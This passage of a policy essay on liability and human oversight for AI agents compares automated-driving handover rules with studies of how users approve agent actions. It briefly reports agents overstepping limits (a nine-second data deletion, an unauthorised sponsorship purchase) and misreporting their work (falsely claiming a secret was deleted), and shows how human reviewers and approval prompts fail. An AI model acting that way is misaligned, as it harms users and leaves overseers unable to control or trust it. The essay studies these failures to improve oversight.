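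The bill would protect many deployers. A deployer would be liable as a developer only if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. Otherwise, if the developer was in court and able to pay, the court would have to dismiss the claim against the deployer. The company behind the traveller's assistant might not be protected, because "developer" includes anyone who designs or codes an AI system, and that company designed the assistant.

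If the developer is bankrupt or out of reach, the deployer may be held liable in its place, according to *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, Durbin and Hawley's summary of the bill. This would help victims, but the bill's definition of "deployer" includes people who use an AI system for personal purposes. Read literally, the bill would let a court make the traveller pay for a bankrupt developer's defect. Congress would do well to exclude private users, because the traveller is not the one who could prevent the harm at the lowest cost and is unlikely to be insured for this liability.

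Senator Mark Warner's bill concerns agents' duties to their users. DLA Piper's *Senator Warner's discussion draft on securing AI agents* (2026) explains that providers would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), protect users' data and keep real-time records of what their agents do. Providers could not let an agent benefit itself at the user's expense, cause reasonably foreseeable harm or act against the user's directions. An agent could pass its authority to another company only with the user's express and specific permission, so the traveller's assistant would need it before giving a courier's agent access to an account the bill covers.

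In return, platforms with at least 50 million American customers or subscribers would have to give registered agents access on fair terms. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that agents would use a separate interface, so the bill does not directly address agents that operate the user's own browser, as Perplexity's agent does on Amazon.

The duties resemble the loyalty a human agent owes, but they don't determine who bears a loss. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive room than expected. The bill doesn't specify whether the booking binds the user, or whether the user, the hotel, the platform or the provider pays the difference. The FTC could penalise a disloyal provider, but a penalty alone would not refund the user.

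### Insurance and compensation without fault

A court judgment is worth little if the company that loses cannot pay. Liability insurance solves that problem for covered claims, but it pays only when the insured company is liable. An injured cyclist who had no claim against anyone would need their own accident insurance, a public health system or a compensation fund.

Some insurers have begun to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader AI exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes. A deployer that accepts such wording may have no insurer to pay the cyclist after an accident.

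Insurers have good reason to be cautious, because many businesses use the same few models. If 10,000 customers each have a 1 per cent chance of a claim in a year and their accidents are unrelated, an insurer can expect about 100 claims a year. But if all of them depend on one model, the insurer could receive no claims for years and then thousands in a week because of a single flaw.

Other insurers sell cover designed for AI. In 2025 Armilla, a start-up, began offering policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London for losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company combines insurance for agents with audits against its own safety standard. Such insurers can encourage precautions by charging less to deployers that limit permissions and keep good logs. But they have few past claims to base prices on, and a policy for poor performance may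 not cover physical injury to a third party.

Legislators could make insurance compulsory, as most countries do for cars. This would matter most for a small tool-server operator that could otherwise go bankrupt after one serious injury. Zhang and Xu suggest requiring providers of high-risk agents to buy insurance or post a bond (money set aside for claims) before certification. But if insurers then refused to cover a new type of agent, nobody could lawfully offer it, even if it were safer than what people use now.

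Haykel describes two alternatives to ordinary liability. One would give companies immunity from lawsuits if they accepted measures such as outside audits and public disclosure. This might prevent some accidents and encourage companies to be open about their mistakes, but on its own it would leave more victims unpaid. The other is a no-fault scheme, which compensates people without deciding who was to blame. New Zealand has long paid for accidental injuries this way.

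A no-fault scheme could pay the cyclist who was injured because snow hid the lane from the car. A levy of ten cents per trip would cover the payments, excluding administrative costs, at the injury rate and cost assumed earlier for the cycle-lane check. A flat levy would charge careful and careless deployers the same rate, so the scheme would need to adjust the levy to each deployer's record or recover money from companies that were at fault.

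## What automated-driving law says about handing over control

Legislators who wrote rules for automated cars had to decide who is responsible when control passes from a person to a machine or back. The American bills on AI agents mostly leave that question open. Under the rules for automated cars, responsibility depends on whether the system helps a driver or replaces one.

### Assistance and automation

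SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving systems into six levels, from 0 (no sustained automation) to 5 (a system that can drive anywhere a person could). The most important legal distinction is between levels 2 and 3.

| Level | What the system does | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| 2, partial automation | Steers and controls the speed | Watch the road all the time and correct the system |
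| 3, conditional automation | Does all the driving under set conditions | Stay ready to take over when the system asks |
| 4, high automation | Does all the driving under set conditions, and stops safely by itself if it has to | Nothing, as long as the system is driving |

The set conditions might include the type of road, the weather and a maximum speed. A level describes what a feature is designed to do, not how well it does it. The person behind the wheel of a car using a level 2 system is still the driver, even if the system goes an hour without a mistake. Tesla's Autopilot is level 2 and Waymo's taxis are level 4. The traveller's car has to be level 4 because it leaves the car park with nobody inside to take over.

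United Nations vehicle rules make the same division. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, covers driver assistance. Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems. *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, from the UK's Vehicle Certification Agency, describes these systems as performing the driving task "instead of the driver" on motorway-type roads.

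### A handover under UN Regulation 157

Regulation 157 came into force in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations. It sets conditions for approving a vehicle type and leaves the duties of drivers and compensation after a crash to national law. Mercedes-Benz obtained the first approval, in Germany, in December 2021. The version in *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) allows a system to keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h, but only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic.

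The system is off each time the driver starts the car. To activate it, the driver must take a deliberate step while belted into the driver's seat and able to take over. The car must also have passed its own checks, be on a suitable road in suitable conditions, and have a working recorder. If any of these conditions stops being met during the trip, the system must normally return control to the driver.

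While the car drives itself, it keeps checking that the driver is available to take over. It needs at least two signs from the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, a conscious head movement or a touch on the controls. Without them, it must warn the driver immediately, and if the driver doesn't respond within 15 seconds, it must prompt them to take over. It must also do so if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or is out of the seat for more than a second.

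This request is called a transition demand. For an event the system knows about in advance, such as the end of the motorway, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before that point if nobody responds. For an unexpected event, such as roadworks or missing lane markings, it must come as soon as the system detects the problem. The car shows a picture of hands on a steering wheel, adds a sound or a vibration, and shuts off any film or game on its built-in screens. Within four seconds, the warning must become stronger and include a vibration.

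The system keeps driving in the meantime. If the driver does not respond, the car starts to stop by itself, but no sooner than ten seconds after the demand to take over began, unless there is a severe failure. At 130 km/h, it travels about 360 metres in those ten seconds. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, the most the regulation normally intends, takes another nine seconds and about 160 metres. Experiments are needed to determine whether someone who was watching a film can understand the traffic within ten seconds.

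Drivers can also take over without being asked, by steering, by braking harder than the system does, or by accelerating while holding the wheel. The force needed on the wheel depends partly on whether the car detects that the driver is paying attention, which makes an accidental takeover less likely. However, the system may weaken or ignore an input that is about to cause a collision. Once the driver has switched the system off, the car must not automatically switch to a lesser function that continues to steer, because the driver could then believe that the car was still monitoring the road when it was only following the lane.

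If nobody takes over, the car performs a "minimum risk manoeuvre", stopping in the safest place it can reach with its hazard lights on. A system approved for more than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes to reach that place, for example on the hard shoulder, while a slower one may stop in its own lane. The car must not move off again without manual input, and the driver cannot reactivate the system until they restart the car. Stopping in a motorway lane is still dangerous, but less so than driving on with nobody able to control the car.

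The recorder stores each activation and deactivation, and each transition demand and the reason for it. It also records when the system suppressed a driver's input, began an emergency manoeuvre, detected a collision or began stopping the vehicle by itself. Each entry has a timestamp accurate to within a second, and investigators must be able to tell which software version was running. The data must survive a serious crash, resist tampering and be readable through a standard port.

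An investigator could therefore establish that the car issued a takeover demand at 10:00:00 and that the driver took the wheel at 10:00:06. The recorder would not show whether the driver understood the situation by then. The required entries also do not include where the destination came from, so if an AI agent had chosen the route, the investigator would have to learn that from another party's records.

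### The newer UN regulation is not yet in force

Regulation 157 covers one kind of system on one kind of road. In June 2026 a UN forum approved rules for automated driving in general, but these do not cover assistance systems, as CTV News noted in *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The main regulation, which will probably be number 185, will take longer to come into effect than the month or so that UN News expected for the rules in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The United Nations (2026) still called it a draft in a notice of 30 July. It will count as adopted, and enter into force, after six months unless more than a fifth of the parties object. The earliest date is therefore the end of January 2027, and a country can give notice that it will not apply the regulation from then.

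The forum also approved a parallel "global technical regulation" under a separate treaty, to which the United States belongs. That text has no direct effect on carmakers. According to the *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, each country is expected to start its own process for putting some or all of it into national law, and a country that finds it cannot do so must tell the forum why.

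Both texts depend less on fixed tests than Regulation 157 does. According to a meeting report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), they rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring after sale and a "safety case". Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. This approach suits software that must handle more situations than any test track can reproduce, but it makes approval depend heavily on evidence that the manufacturer selects. A safety case could also help injured people, since it shows which dangers the manufacturer had considered before the accident.

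The new rules keep the handover for systems that need one. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, the rules distinguish features that rely on a "fallback user" from features that don't. If a feature relies on a fallback user, the car must check that the user is ready before it transfers control, and must bring itself to a safe condition if nobody responds. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal for the official guidance, would clarify that both kinds of feature must aim to stop the car in a safe place that traffic rules allow. Stopping in a cycle lane would normally not meet this requirement. Vehicles will also need a recorder, and manufacturers will have to report on how their systems perform in use.

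The rules will go on changing. GlobalAutoRegs lists at least two further rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029.

### Great Britain: a company answers while the car drives

Under the UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, who is responsible depends on how a car is authorised. The government may authorise a car only if one of its features can drive it "safely and legally" in particular locations and circumstances. 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explains that each authorisation must specify those locations and circumstances, how a person engages and disengages the feature, and whether it needs a "user-in-charge".

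Every authorised car must have an authorised self-driving entity. This company, typically the carmaker or the software developer, is responsible for how the car drives and is named on a public register, according to SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*. The government can fine the company, order it to fix a problem, or suspend the authorisation. The company also commits a crime if it withholds important safety information.

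The user-in-charge is a person in the car who could control it but isn't doing so while the automated-driving feature is engaged. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, that person commits no offence for how the car is driven. If the car runs a red light, the company has to explain it. The immunity doesn't cover the person's own condition or qualifications, so a drunk user-in-charge can still be prosecuted.

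Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a user's immunity ends when they take control. It also ends if they ignore a transition demand until the time for responding runs out, because otherwise a sleeping user would be better protected than an alert one. A user who takes control still has immunity for an offence that results from what happened before the takeover, provided that their own driving since then has met the standard of a careful and competent driver. Suppose the system drifts towards the wrong lane and demands a takeover, the user takes control six seconds later, and the car clips a barrier one second after that. The user is immune for an offence that results from the drift if they drove to that standard during that second.

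All of this concerns criminal liability. A separate 2018 law covers compensation, and under it the car's insurer normally pays the victim and may then claim from whoever was at fault.

The traveller could not be a user-in-charge, because the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires that person to be inside the car. A car that drives empty must be authorised for use without a user-in-charge, and it needs a licensed operator to oversee it in addition to the authorised company. The Act makes it an offence to use a vehicle with neither a driver nor licensed oversight. It gives no specific role to the deployer of an AI assistant that only tells the car where to go. In a case like the traveller's, an investigator would find the company behind the driving system on the register, but not the tool server that produced the coordinates.

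The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* is not yet fully in force. The section defining the user-in-charge had not taken effect when the Act received Royal Assent in May 2024. The government aims to complete the scheme in the second half of 2027, and planned to permit small commercial driverless services from spring 2026.

### Germany: keeper, driver and technical supervisor

Germany's Road Traffic Act has covered level 3 since 2017. Unlike the British Act, it treats the person who switches the system on as the driver even while the system steers. That driver may look away from the road but must stay alert enough to take over without delay, either when the system requests it or when obvious circumstances show that the system can no longer cope. If a tyre bursts and the system issues no transition demand, a German driver who did nothing could be at fault, whereas a British user-in-charge would generally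 be entitled to wait for the demand.

The driver is liable for an injury unless they can show that they were not at fault. A driver who looked away lawfully and responded promptly has a good chance of showing this, and the car's stored data would be the main evidence. The car must record its position and the time whenever control switches between the driver and the system, the system tells the driver to take over, or the system develops a fault.

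The keeper is the person who runs the car at their own expense and decides how it is used, usually the owner. Keepers are strictly liable for injuries their vehicles cause in operation, except in cases of force majeure. This rule is much older than automation. It lets a pedestrian trace a number plate to a keeper and an insurer without first finding out whether a person or a program was driving.

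Since July 2021, German law has also allowed level 4 vehicles in approved areas, with a detailed ordinance following in July 2022. These vehicles need no driver, but a human technical supervisor must be able to switch off the driving function and approve unusual manoeuvres. The supervisor does not have to watch the vehicle continuously. For example, if a broken-down van blocks the road and the only way past crosses a solid line, the car stops and sends the supervisor a proposed manoeuvre to approve or reject.

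The car must check any manoeuvre that the supervisor orders. If the manoeuvre would endanger anyone, the car must refuse it and enter a minimal-risk state. This important limit on human authority would make equal sense for commands from an AI agent. A carmaker could hardly argue that its car had to accept a destination in a cycle lane if the same car could reject a dangerous order from a trained supervisor.

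If the traveller owned the car and lived in Berlin, they would be its keeper. They would be strictly liable to the cyclist and would have to make sure that somebody carried out the supervisor's tasks, probably by paying the carmaker or a specialist company. This is a lot to expect of someone who typed one sentence into a phone, although compulsory insurance would cover most of the cost of an accident. In Germany, the keeper of a level 4 vehicle must also store certain data, including commands sent to the vehicle from outside, so there should be a record of the coordinates the car received but not of the words "north entrance".

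### Benavides v. Tesla

With driver assistance, responsibility does not change in this way during the trip, because the person is the driver throughout. The maker can still be liable. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. It hit a parked SUV and the two people standing next to it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

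Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame. He had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had designed Autopilot for motorways but let drivers use it on other roads, and had not warned them adequately. Tesla also said it did not have important data from the crash, but an expert for the plaintiffs later recovered it from the car's computer.

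In August 2025 the jury assigned 33 per cent of the responsibility to Tesla and the rest to McGee, who had already settled with the plaintiffs. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives the compensatory damages as $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. These sums are Tesla's third of about $129 million, because Florida generally makes each defendant in a case like this pay only its share. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages.

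The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla's appeal is pending in the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. In a brief filed on 9 July, business groups argue that the verdict would create a duty to install features that are not standard in the industry, and that the punitive award is excessive, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's summary, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026). On the same day Florida's attorney general, joined by Alabama's and Georgia's, asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, as Electrek reports in *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would reduce the punitive damages to about $128 million if the court counted only Tesla's share of the compensatory damages.

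The business groups have a point that a jury's view after a fatal crash is a poor basis for technical standards. But since 2021, Regulation 157 has already required automated systems to check what road the car is on before they engage, and McGee could not have activated such a system on a road with an intersection like that one. If the verdict survives, deployers of AI agents should take it seriously. Their terms also tend to make the user responsible for watching everything, and the jury held Tesla one-third responsible even though it had told drivers much the same.

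### What AI agents could borrow

Several features of these laws would be useful for agents that operate software and machines:

| Feature | Automated driving | A version for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Defined conditions of use | Approved roads, speeds and weather | Approved tasks, systems and spending limits, which software enforces |
| A clear signal | Lights, sound and vibration that grow stronger | A message stating which decision the person must now make, and what the agent has already done |
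| Enough time | At least ten seconds before the car starts to stop | A deadline that fits the decision, perhaps hours for a large payment |
| A safe default | A controlled stop | No payment, no deletion, doors locked |
| A record of control | The time and reason for each change, and the software version | Who or what approved each action, and the model version |
| One responsible company | An authorised company on a public register | A registered deployer that must answer for what the agent does |

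Some deployers already have parts of this. AP2's payment mandates enforce a user's conditions, and the Corolla in Ramabadran and colleagues' tests braked whenever a command expired. A2A's "authorization required" status resembles a transition demand, but companies that use it still have to decide how long an agent waits and what it does if nobody answers. Those decisions matter most when the user is asleep, as in Yao's example of the agent that bought a sponsorship in Davos.

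Deployers of AI agents could easily copy two less obvious rules from Regulation 157. An automated driving system cannot start unless its recorder works, so a deployer could block an agent from acting whenever its logging fails. The car also may not switch to a lesser mode without telling the driver, so the driver knows which tasks are theirs. Similarly, an assistant that has lost its connection to the car's lock sensor should say so rather than keep reporting that the car is locked.

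Naming one company would help the cyclist most, because they would know whom to approach first. Other companies may also have to pay, since the authorised company in Britain can have claims against its suppliers. For the traveller's assistant, the deployer is the natural choice.

### Where the comparison fails

Stopping a car almost always reduces the danger, but many software tasks have no equivalent safe action. If an agent stops halfway through moving a company's customer records, some may exist twice and others not at all. If it stops controlling a heating system in January, the pipes may freeze. The deployer has to design a safe state for each kind of task, though some tasks have none after a certain point. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, less time than Regulation 157 gives a driver to respond, so a warning during it would have been useless. In such cases the agent has to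 pause before it issues the command.

A handover also depends on the system recognising that it needs help. Regulation 157 requires a car to recognise every situation where it must return control, and the manufacturer must demonstrate this for a narrow set of roads. General-purpose agents work in far more varied settings and often fail without noticing. An agent that wrongly treats a task as finished has no reason to ask for help. In Shapira and colleagues' study, for example, an agent wrongly reported that a secret had been deleted.

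An automated car can also check the seat, the belt and the driver's eyes before it relies on the driver. A deployer that counts on a reply to a notification has no comparable evidence that anyone is available, and the traveller may be in a tunnel with no phone signal. There may also be several people to ask. When the courier's agent needs permission to unlock the car, the traveller can decide whether to allow it, but only the courier's company may know whether the courier has arrived.

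The most serious difference is that no authority has approved the traveller's assistant. In Britain, the user-in-charge gets immunity because the government has first decided that the car can drive itself safely in those circumstances, and a company has accepted responsibility for how it drives. The assistant's deployer can replace the model without asking anyone, whereas the approval rules for cars cover software changes, and a car's recorder has to identify the software that was running. If a legislature gave users of AI agents the same immunity without first requiring approval, it would be relying on the deployers' own opinion of what their agents can safely do.

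## Whether people can supervise a system that acts for them

Transition demands and approval prompts rely on a person to notice a problem, understand it and act before it causes harm. In experiments, most drivers respond to an alarm within a few seconds, though they may need much longer to drive well again. Users of AI agents often approve a harmful action or accept faulty work without noticing anything wrong.

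### How quickly drivers take over

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Nearly all the studies used simulators. They measured the time from a takeover request, or from the appearance of a danger, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The studies reported 520 average times for different groups and conditions, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

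Drivers' average response times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, largely because some situations were more urgent. In the slowest case, drivers had a 60-second countdown and little reason to hurry. The mean was about 2.3 seconds in the most urgent situations and 4 seconds in the least urgent. Drivers who responded slowly may therefore have chosen to wait, and those who responded quickly may have had no time to look around first.

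Holding a device such as a phone added an average of 1.33 seconds to the time drivers needed to take over, compared with 0.29 seconds for a visual task that left the hands free. Drivers were one second faster the second time they had to take over. A participant who has just practised may therefore do better than an owner whose car has needed no help for months.

The slowest drivers matter most for safety, but average takeover times don't show them. Times also varied more between individuals in conditions with longer averages. Martens and Zhang, two of the researchers, warn in *Transition from automated to manual driving* (2020) that some participants could have taken much longer than the averages. They also point out that the analysis measured how fast people took over, not how well.

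A driver can grab the wheel before checking whether there is a car in the next lane. In a 2014 simulator study, Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after the automation switched off. UN Regulation 157 gives a driver at least ten seconds before the car begins to stop. Most people can take the wheel in that time, but they may not be able to drive well yet.

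Earlier reviews summarised by Zhang and colleagues support a similar conclusion. One judged that a fully distracted driver needs at least seven seconds, and another considered ten seconds adequate but added that the driver's state and the traffic also matter. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, 2025) describes a trade-off in which drivers with more time generally take over later but perform better.

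Drivers who are supposed to watch the road continuously don't always do so. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, reported on 14 people who each drove a Tesla with Autopilot for a month. They triggered 3,858 attention warnings in about 12,000 miles. They usually responded quickly, but as they learned how the warnings worked, they looked away or took their hands off the wheel more often around the time of a warning. The human driver in the DrivingBench tests braked in time on all ten failed runs, but they had a foot over the brake, expected trouble and were in a slow car.

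### How often users approve an agent's requests

Responding to an AI agent's approval prompt takes more judgement than responding to a takeover alarm in a partly automated car. A driver who hears the alarm knows that something needs attention, but the agent's user has to decide whether anything is wrong, and usually nothing is.

Most of the data comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of requests for permission to act. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99 per cent if 1 action in 100 were harmful. The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. This is more telling because they evidently read the plans, even if they may reject many as a matter of preference.

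Many users stop answering permission prompts. According to Anthropic, 62 per cent have at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows that people supervise an agent differently as they gain experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share is over 40 per cent. But experienced users interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

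Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening. That is plausible, and the new method is a sensible way to supervise work that the user can undo. However, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction, and the data does not show how many interruptions prevented harm. People who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start. An interruption comes too late if the action takes only seconds, as the PocketOS deletion did.

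Interviews suggest that people rarely watch agents closely. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers monitored an agent little while it worked, and did much of their supervising beforehand by planning the task and setting limits. Some practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) skipped the agent's displayed reasoning because it took too long to read or contained too much information.

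Users have understandable reasons to stop reviewing approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found failures in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt did not give the user enough information to judge the action. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains.

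### Whether people catch an agent's mistakes

To test approval prompts, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do programming tasks with an agent. Partway through each session, the company replaced one ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

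The testers knew they were being evaluated, though not for what, and they weren't working on their own projects. People may be more careful with files they could lose. Anthropic also had an interest in the testers doing badly, because it published the result to support its decision to replace most prompts with an automatic check. Even so, six in seven testers failed to stop a command that most people would recognise as dangerous, which suggests that they weren't reading the prompts.

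*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 36 people each completed six programming tasks with an agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained an error that passed the automatic checks. The researchers had told participants that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the error in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

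Advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of the hidden errors, compared with 17 per cent for beginners. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants spent longer on the tasks where they fixed the error, an average of 10.8 minutes, than on those where they missed it, an average of 5.8 minutes.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. When a task with a hidden error came straight after one where the checks had failed, participants fixed the error in 12 of 24 cases. When a task without errors came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. The second group had only six people, so the exact figures are unreliable.

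People also miss errors in ordinary web tasks. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants asked an agent to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the twelve attempts produced a wrong result, even though participants could follow and correct the agent's work. Another participant wanted a pizza, but the final order also included garlic puffs and fries.

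The researchers then designed a clearer display, which listed the task's requirements, used green ticks to show whether the agent had met each one, and linked to the evidence. People found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy barely changed, from 73 to 77 per cent. When they wrongly accepted a bad answer, their average confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7. One likely reason is that the ticks were based on the agent's reasoning, so requirements it wrongly assessed as met got ticks too.

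In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested agents on websites with manipulative designs, such as pre-ticked boxes. The designs often misled the agents. Human supervision helped, but it also tired the supervisors and narrowed their attention.

The long-term evidence is harder to interpret. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written code on GitHub. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1 per cent in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8 per cent in the second half. Comments per review fell by 22 per cent between people's earliest and latest reviews. The approval rate for human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient in general. But the AI-written code may have improved, in which case approving more of it would be reasonable.

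### Reviewing 200 actions an hour

Suppose an agent takes 200 actions an hour and a person spends 10 seconds reviewing each one. Reviewing them all takes just over 33 minutes of every hour. One reviewer could not keep up with two such agents, because their actions would take about 67 minutes an hour to review.

The number of harmful actions that get through is 2 × (1 − the detection rate). In a 40-hour week, the agent attempts 80 harmful actions, and the reviewer spends about 22 hours checking:

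| Share of harmful actions caught | Comparable result | Harmful actions that pass each hour | Harmful actions that pass each week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Anthropic's testers after 50 or more prompts | 1.90 | 76 |
| 13.6% | Anthropic's testers overall | 1.73 | 69 |
| 39% | Programmers with hidden errors | 1.22 | 49 |
| 90% | An imagined excellent reviewer | 0.20 | 8 |

The third row is optimistic, because the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study spent several minutes on each task, while a reviewer here has 10 seconds. The first row may be closer to ordinary use, since at 200 actions an hour the reviewer reaches the fiftieth prompt after 15 minutes.

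If the excellent reviewer also refused 1 per cent of the 198 harmless actions, they would make about two mistaken refusals an hour, slightly more than the 1.8 correct ones. About half of the refusals would then delay useful work for no benefit, which would give the user another reason to turn the prompts off.

Whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends on how much harm the system's mistakes can do. A deployer could tolerate the nuisance of eight badly named files a week, but not eight cars stopping in cycle lanes.

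### The Tempe crash and the "moral crumple zone"

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" to describe how a person who supervises an automated system can be blamed for a failure they had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the company behind it.

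A common example is the crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. An Uber test car was driving itself at night with a safety operator behind the wheel when it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept changing its classification of her and did not correctly predict her path. It sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before the collision.

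No driver could have used that warning, because even the shortest average takeover time in Zhang and colleagues' analysis was more than three times as long. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking while its own system was driving, and had reduced the crew from two operators to one. Uber's managers could review video of the operators but rarely did.

Prosecutors decided in 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber with a crime. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. The only person convicted of a crime was the one in the driver's seat, as one would expect from Elish's idea.

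But the operator was paid to watch the road, whether or not an alarm sounded, and the NTSB found that a phone had been a distraction throughout the trip. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Someone who accepts a supervisor's role and is able to perform it shares the fault if they neglect it. If the law excused them because the company was also careless, supervisors would have one less reason to pay attention.

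The NTSB's findings are consistent with both views. The board named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. Uber could have predicted that someone alone in a car that rarely needed help would become less attentive, and could have done something about it.

The case against a typical user of an AI agent is much weaker. The traveller wanted a car brought to a station and never agreed to be a safety operator. If the prompt named only the north entrance, even a careful person would have had no way to notice a problem. When 86 per cent of paid testers approve a dangerous command, it is hard to call one user unusually careless for doing the same. Common behaviour can still be careless, but a deployer that knows about such results should not rely on the user's approval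 as its main safeguard.

### What makes supervision real

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) studied how scientists in a computational biology laboratory evaluate AI agents. They argue that a supervisor needs to know what the system can and can't do, see enough of its actions, have meaningful control over it, and be able to intervene in time. They warn that users who lack these become "moral crumple zones", people who are blamed for failures they had little control over.

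A useful prompt would describe the effect of the action, such as exactly where the car will stop, rather than the command. Its information would come from a source other than the agent. The traveller would also need a stop button that works while the car is moving.

Fewer prompts would help too. Suppose the agent that takes 200 actions an hour asked for approval of only the 10 riskiest, and both harmful ones were among them. The reviewer could spend two minutes on each and finish in 20 minutes instead of 33. This works only if the deployer can identify the risky actions in advance, and any harmful action outside the 10 would pass without review.

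People can also do some of the supervision before the agent starts. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of supervising agents, with 48 participants on live websites. Agents attempted fewer problematic actions when supervision centred on a plan, but planning did less to help people correct a problematic action once it had appeared. This fits Anthropic's finding that users examine plans more critically than single commands. But a plan can't cover everything. The traveller might approve "bring the car to the north entrance" without learning which coordinates the tool server would choose.

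Passi and Singh say that a business that assigns an employee to supervise an agent should also give them the time, training and authority to do the job. An employee who has to approve 200 actions an hour alongside other work, or who gets into trouble for delaying the agent, has little chance of preventing harm.

A deployer can measure whether its reviewers are effective. Airports test their screeners by inserting fake images of weapons into X-ray scans, and a deployer could insert harmless copies of dangerous requests and count how many its reviewers refuse. Showing reviewers their results might also improve their performance. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants fixed 28 per cent of hidden errors in the first round and 51 per cent in the second, after seeing their first-round results, though practice may explain part of the gain. If reviewers still refused only one in seven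 planted requests, the deployer would need another way to stop the dangerous requests they miss.

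## Where oversight can stop or correct an action

People are poor at spotting one harmful request among hundreds of harmless ones, so a deployer needs other places to catch mistakes. The table covers a request like the traveller's, from the day the user connects the assistant until after the trip.

| Point of intervention | Who controls it | What they can see | Time available | How it tends to fail |
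|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granting permission | User, within the choices the deployer and carmaker offer | The scope, but not the commands that will follow | Minutes or days | The scope is too broad |
| Approving a plan | User | The steps, as the agent describes them | Seconds to minutes | The plan omits the detail that matters |
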